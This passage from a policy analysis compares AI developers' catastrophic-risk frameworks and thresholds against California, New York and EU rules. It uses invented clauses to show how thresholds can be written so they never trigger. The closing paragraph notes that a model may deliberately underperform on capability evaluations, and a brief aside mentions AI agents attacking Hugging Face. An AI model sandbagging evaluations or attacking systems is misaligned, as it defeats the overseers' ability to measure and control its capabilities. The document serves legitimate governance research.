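| *State definition, for comparison* | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Abilities that "meaningfully increase" the risk of severe harm |
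| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Nearly the same |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Harm a model directly causes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, 2026 | None | Significant help with weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
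| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | The voluntary policy leaves SB 53's figure to compliance documents | Tiers of ability for each risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | None | Significant uplift to an attacker |
| Amazon, February 2025 | None | Lets a non-expert "reliably" make and deploy a weapon |
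| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | Share of restricted questions answered; rate of dishonesty |

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has made the most detailed comparison of developers' published frameworks. In it, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

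The totals ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, 17 points above the highest total. The remaining 48 points, more than half of every company's shortfall, required practices that no company had fully adopted.

Every company scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, and Stelling and colleagues objected to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without measurable conditions. OpenAI's figure of thousands of victims is a better measure of severity than those words, but a complete risk tolerance would also state how likely such a harm must be before OpenAI would hold back a model, and OpenAI doesn't give that.

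The companies also generally failed to say what level of capability would make them pause development. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already identified. These low scores matter more under the EU Code, which requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, than under the state acts, which cover a fixed list of conduct.

SaferAI builds quantitative risk models itself, and its criteria unsurprisingly favour frameworks that use numbers. But a precise figure can be a poor measure of danger, as xAI's refusal rate shows. The scores also rate only what companies wrote, not how closely they follow it. Vague wording lowered companies' scores, but it helps them legally because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework.

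Stelling and colleagues also warned that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a justified update from a weakened commitment. The state acts require developers to justify material changes, but this duty doesn't cover a separate voluntary policy.

### Why a company would keep two documents

The companies present the second document as a way to keep the first one ambitious. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic says much the same about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

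The argument has some force. If breaking any promise in a safety policy could lead to a penalty of $1 million per violation, the company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. A separate policy lets a company make a difficult commitment and change it if it doesn't work, without asking whether it has broken the law. It also lets the company concentrate on disasters far above the statutory minimum, from which a long list of legal duties might otherwise distract it.

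The less flattering reading is that the split confines enforceable promises to the legal minimum, and comparing OpenAI's two documents gives this reading considerable support. The Preparedness Framework specifies what OpenAI will do at each threshold. A model at High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before external release. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same thresholds but replaces these commitments with a general promise of "appropriate" mitigations and a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

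The Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard would have mattered in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads until they met stricter security rules. Some Astra training continued under the new rules. An outsider can ask whether OpenAI halted development as promised, or whether the new rules amounted to the Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no promise specific enough to check in this way.

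The Midas Project's complaint in February also depended on the Preparedness Framework's wording about the safeguards a model with High cyber capability needs. The compliance document OpenAI published three months later has no equivalent sentence, so a watchdog would find it much harder to bring a similar complaint under SB 53. OpenAI also had to prepare for EU enforcement in August, so the timing doesn't prove that it wanted to avoid another such complaint.

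Anthropic's case is more mixed. When it announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, it rewrote its voluntary policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 instead separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though it isn't obliged to.

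Anthropic published the new text with its reasons. Its main reason was that if one company paused, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a legal framework, provided the developer also published the new text and its reasons. The split mainly removed the possibility of a penalty for breaking the old promise while it was still in force.

A developer can still face legal action over a policy it calls voluntary. Both acts prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether in the compliance document or elsewhere. If a company stated in a voluntary policy that it tests every model for help with nerve agents, but had stopped doing so, the Attorney General could rely on that prohibition. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

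The two documents may also become harder to keep so different once the RAISE Act, which requires detail, takes effect in January. A general promise of appropriate safeguards will look inadequate when the same company has published a much more specific one elsewhere.

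## Thresholds that would never trigger, and whether they are lawful

Promised safeguards, however detailed, do little if no model ever reaches the threshold that activates them. California lawmakers once planned to require developers to disclose each time a model exceeded a threshold, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the July 2025 draft. Under that plan, a developer whose thresholds were unreachable would have had nothing to disclose.

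A developer can write a threshold that would never trigger in at least six ways, on purpose or by accident. The example clauses below are invented. Each verdict assumes its clause is the developer's only threshold for that risk, because the same wording could be harmless in the top tier of several. A signatory whose tiers don't meet the EU Code hasn't automatically broken the AI Act, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

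Commentators tend to read SB 53 as undemanding, which would favour all six clauses. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) scored the act an average of 1.75 out of 5 on a set of governance principles, and objected that on governance it only requires large developers to describe what they do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a flexible framework that lets companies fill in the requirements. In September 2025, California State Assembly staff wrote that the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

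If "whether" is right, a developer could comply by admitting that it doesn't manage a risk. But the act requires developers to implement and follow protocols, and a court may not give the staff passage's wording much weight, because the passage also leaves injuries out of the harm definition. The verdicts below assume that a framework has to address the whole range of catastrophic risk, which seems the better reading, though no court has confirmed it.

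### Six ways to write the clause

#### A harm figure far above the legal line

> Invented specimen: "We will add safeguards once a model could enable a chemical attack that kills 10,000 people."

This design is the easiest to recognise, because the reader only has to compare the number with fifty and check whether it counts injuries. Words such as "global" or "existential" can have the same effect without a number.

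The company may have taken its figure from emergency planning. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that the UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The clause may also come from a voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its own sense and leaves SB 53's definition to a separate compliance document, so a reader should check that document before objecting to the clause.

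The clause probably fails in California, because section 22757.12(a)(2) requires thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk starts at 51 victims. The developer might make the clause comply by explaining why weaker models couldn't contribute to smaller attacks. New York's section 1421(1)(b) has the same wording but requires detail, so an unexplained figure is riskier there. The EU Code sets no minimum number of victims. Instead, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it would struggle to do that for an attack that kills 9,000 people.

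#### A capability far beyond any model in prospect

> Invented specimen: "We will add safeguards once a model can run a national chemical weapons programme without human help."

A threshold that requires far more ability than an attacker needs suggests that it would never trigger. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, for example, did not have a national weapons programme. Another sign is that the developer has no test for the ability and no plan to build one.

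Calling an ability out of reach requires some caution, though. OpenAI published its upper cyber threshold in April 2025, and sixteen months later the company could not rule out that one of its models had met it.

The developer may sincerely believe that partial help adds little, since an attacker who can't complete the last step has no weapon. This makes the clause the hardest of the six to judge in both states. The clause doesn't name a harm figure, so the Attorney General would have to show that a weaker model could materially contribute to 51 casualties, and the acts leave most of that technical judgement to the company. The result is uncertain in both California and New York, though a developer in New York would find it hard to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds without mentioning lesser abilities.

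The clause probably fails the EU Code, again because of the justification that Measure 4.1 requires. The forecast that Measure 1.1 requires would also draw attention to a tier that the provider doesn't expect to reach for decades.

#### A demand for proof

> Invented specimen: "We will add safeguards once conclusive evidence shows that one of our models has caused mass casualties."

This clause is defective because it uses "has caused" where the statutes use "could pose", so it applies only after harm has occurred. A clause that applies only once harm is certain has the same defect.

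Developers reasonably worry about false alarms. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) recalled that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and said that far more powerful models had since had little effect on the threat landscape. Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, was writing about when governments should regulate, not about companies' thresholds, and he wrote nineteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

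This clause almost certainly fails everywhere. Both states require the developer to assess capabilities that could pose a foreseeable risk, and they have a separate term, "critical safety incident", for harm that has already happened. Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and a past disaster isn't a capability. An incident can still be a useful extra trigger. Under Measure 1.3, serious incidents and near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework.

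A less obvious version of such a threshold requires a statistically significant result from a trial too small to produce one. In the earlier worked example, detecting a rise from 25 to 35 percent in the success rate per step took about 330 people in each group. With 50 in each group, the trial would miss that rise about four times in five. The state acts set no standard for tests, so this version would be hard to challenge under them. The EU Code requires rigorous evaluations, and its glossary mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical power as ways to show rigour.

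#### A requirement that this model alone makes the harm possible

> Invented specimen: "We will add safeguards once a chemical attack could not happen without our model."

Typical wording includes "uniquely", "essential" and "would not occur without", which reflects ordinary causation. A safeguard saves nobody if the attacker would have succeeded anyway, and courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

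That test fails when several parties each do enough to cause the harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, gives the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions wouldn't have saved the worker. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

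The clause probably does not comply with California or New York law, because both states' definitions require only that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. It probably does not comply with the EU Code either, because Appendix 1.4 describes the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and a model can lower those barriers even if a rival's model also does.

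#### A baseline that rises with rival models

> Invented specimen: "We will add safeguards once our model gives attackers significantly more help than the best model already available."

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline for new weapons. If a baseline has no date, as with "currently available tools", each release raises it and makes the threshold harder to reach.

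In the worked example, attackers without a model complete each of five steps 25 percent of the time. Suppose competing companies release five models, each raising that rate by another four points, and the companies treat a rise as significant only if it is at least five points over the best existing model. No model triggers the clause, but the rate per step reaches 45 percent. An attack is then about nineteen times as likely to succeed as it was without a model, which adds roughly one attack above the statutory line every three years. With a fixed baseline and a threshold of 32 percent, the second model would have needed safeguards, because it raises the rate to 33 percent.

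The innocent explanation is that attackers can switch to the rival model, so extra safeguards on this one achieve little.

The clause probably fails in both states for help with weapons, because their exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from another foundation model. That exclusion isn't relevant to cyberattacks that a model carries out itself, so the state would have to rely on the words "materially contribute" there, and the result is less certain.

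The EU Code leaves unclear whether developers may use other companies' models as a comparison for safety. Williams and colleagues point out that it allows this for security, since Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security rules if a more capable one is free to download. Appendix 2 suggests that the same doesn't apply to safety. It allows lighter treatment for a model that resembles a "safe reference model", which must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter's publication. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The most dangerous rival model would hardly meet those conditions.

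#### A measure taken after safeguards

> This threshold is an invented example: "We will add safeguards once a model, with its filters on, answers more than 5 percent of requests for help with chemical weapons."

A good filter would keep even a very dangerous model below this threshold, as with xAI's refusal rate. Refusal rates and phrases such as "as deployed" are the usual signs of this problem. Excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show that Microsoft's lowest risk level for weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about them, while Google DeepMind's thresholds describe what a model might do "absent mitigation measures".

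A developer does need to know how dangerous a model is with its safeguards on, since that is the version the public gets. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. They use the first to decide whether the model would be dangerous without extra safeguards, and the second to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release it. The specimen could be a sensible second threshold, but this developer has not set a first one.

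The order of duties in the state acts probably determines whether a developer can count a filter when assessing a model's capabilities. California's section 22757.12(a)(2) concerns thresholds for capabilities, and paragraph (3) concerns mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments. If the assessment already counts the filter, it can't show whether the model needs one. Someone who stole the model's weights would also run the model without the filter. xAI could argue that refusals are part of what a model can do, but that defence is weak for a filter separate from the model.

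The clause almost certainly does not comply with the EU Code. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give their testers adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to try at least as hard as a relevant attacker would to draw out the model's abilities.

### The verdicts together

| Design, if it is the only threshold for the risk | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code |
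|---|---|---|---|
| Harm figure far above the line | Probably fails: § 22757.12(a)(2) with § 22757.11(c)(1) | Probably fails: § 1421(1)(b) with § 1420(3)(a) | Probably fails: justification in Measure 4.1 |
| Capability far beyond any model in prospect | Uncertain: § 22757.12(a)(2) | Uncertain, but riskier: "in detail", § 1421(1) | Probably fails: justification in Measure 4.1 |
| Proof that harm has occurred or is certain | Almost certainly fails: "could pose", § 22757.12(a)(2) | Almost certainly fails: "could pose", § 1421(1)(b) | Almost certainly fails: tiers based on capabilities, Measure 4.1 |
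| This model alone | Probably fails: "materially contribute", § 22757.11(c)(1) | Probably fails: "materially contribute", § 1420(3)(a) | Probably fails: Appendix 1.4 with Measure 4.1 |
| Baseline that rises with rivals | Probably fails for weapons help: § 22757.11(c)(2)(A). Uncertain for attacks by the model itself | Probably fails for weapons help: § 1420(3)(b)(i). Uncertain for attacks by the model itself | Uncertain, probably fails: Measure 4.1 with Appendix 2 |
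| Measured after safeguards | Probably fails: § 22757.12(a)(2) and (3) | Probably fails: § 1421(1)(b) and (c) | Almost certainly fails: Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 |

### The argument over marginal risk

Thresholds that require a model to be the sole cause of a harm and thresholds that compare it with rival models both measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to whatever would exist without it. Few people object to using some baseline, but there is disagreement about whether it should include other companies' models.

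*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. The distinction matters because some people who defend marginal risk mean only risk measured against the pre-AI baseline. Casado, for example, wants policy to focus on the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

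#### The companies' defence

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, conclude that reducing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

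Anthropic makes the fullest case for taking competitors into account. It worries that if one company paused, less careful developers would set the pace, and it argues that the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies may be unable to keep a fixed baseline without industry-wide standards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

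OpenAI's clause is easier to defend in law than the hypothetical one about rival models. It lowers safeguards after a model has crossed a threshold, so the threshold still triggers when a model is dangerous. Neither state requires mitigations to be adequate, so such a clause is probably lawful in both if it is published. A signatory of the EU Code would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

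#### The critics

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably compare their models with those of rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and a company knows much less about a rival's model than about its own. Even a correct comparison proves little unless attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. Accidents are a separate problem, because harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, regardless of what rivals do.

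They also note that the practice is unusual. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest precedent they found is in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may seem to add little risk if many already do, but those laboratories operate under strict oversight.

*marginal risk is bs*, a newsletter post, argues that a company can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1 percent to the risk every month, the total grows by about 10 percent a month, yet no single company's contribution looks serious. The Frontier Model Forum warns of the same effect, which it calls "risk creep".

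A commenter on the post disputed its rough estimate that each developer adds between a third and a tenth of the total risk. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and only a 10 percent chance of making it safe. The first such system decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is about 89 percent with three developers and 86 percent with two, so the third adds only about three points. The correction is fair, but it also supports the critics' main complaint, because the third developer could pass a marginal test in a situation that nobody would call acceptable.

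GovAI thinks the competitive problem is real but criticizes Anthropic's old escape clause, which let the company weaken its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones. It thinks the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to understate increases in risk. Under the current policy, Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must approve any risk report that relies partly on marginal risk. Anthropic has also promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar, so comparison with rivals can also raise standards.

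The critics have the stronger case on the threshold itself. A developer with a fixed, dated baseline can still take rivals into account later, when it chooses safeguards, and the baseline provides a record of how dangerous the models have become. The case is better for adjusting safeguards in response to a rival than for adjusting the threshold, but only if outsiders can check the developer's claim about that rival.

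### Unreached thresholds that are sound

A threshold can be sound even if no model has reached it. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and a threshold is useful only if the developer sets it before a model crosses it. A developer that waited for its test results could set the threshold just above the latest score. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes tiers as a way to specify responses in advance, which forces a company to plan them.

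A developer may have set its thresholds in good faith even if none of its models has reached one, because the models may be weak. Readers therefore need to ask whether a model capable of causing harm just severe enough to meet the statutory definition would reach at least one threshold.

#### Working the test

A reader can check a framework against each kind of conduct in the state definition by imagining an incident that harms 51 people or destroys slightly more than a billion dollars of property. The reader then describes the weakest model that could materially contribute to the incident with its safeguards off, and checks whether that model would reach at least one of the framework's tiers. If it would reach none, the framework should explain why.

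Suppose a developer's framework has these two invented tiers for chemical weapons:

- **Tier 1:** with the model's help, beginners complete each of five laboratory steps at least 40 percent of the time.
- **Tier 2:** the model can design a new chemical agent and direct its production without human help.

The framework looks reasonable. Tier 1 is measurable and not far above the 25 percent that beginners manage alone, and the developer can plan for Tier 2.

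On the figures in the worked example, a model that raises beginners' success rate to 35 percent would add one attack above the statutory harm level every twelve and a half years. The model reaches neither tier, so the set of thresholds fails unless the developer can defend treating that risk as immaterial.

Lowering Tier 1 to 32 percent would cover this model but leave no safety margin. A margin of four points would put the tier at 28 percent, and a trial would need about 3,400 people in each group to detect a rise that small. The developer would do better to add a different kind of test, such as having chemists judge whether the model can help people complete the steps where they usually fail.

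The framework also fails because both tiers concern only the creation of a weapon, while the state definition covers help with its "creation or release". Someone who had stolen a toxic industrial chemical wouldn't need a laboratory. If a model gave that person expert-level help with releasing it in a crowded building, 51 people could be seriously hurt, and the model might score zero on both tiers. The developer needs a tier for release, or a reason to think that a model's help would add nothing to what is already public.

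EU law sets no minimum amount of harm that a developer could place its thresholds just above. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would therefore start from the smallest harm it would call systemic, and would have to include manipulation among the risks it covers.

Passing the test shows that a suitable tier exists, but the developer's evaluations may still fail to detect when a model reaches it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, stress that evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do. A better prompt or further training may reveal more, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. A model that scores 31 percent against a threshold of 32 percent may therefore already be capable of exceeding it.
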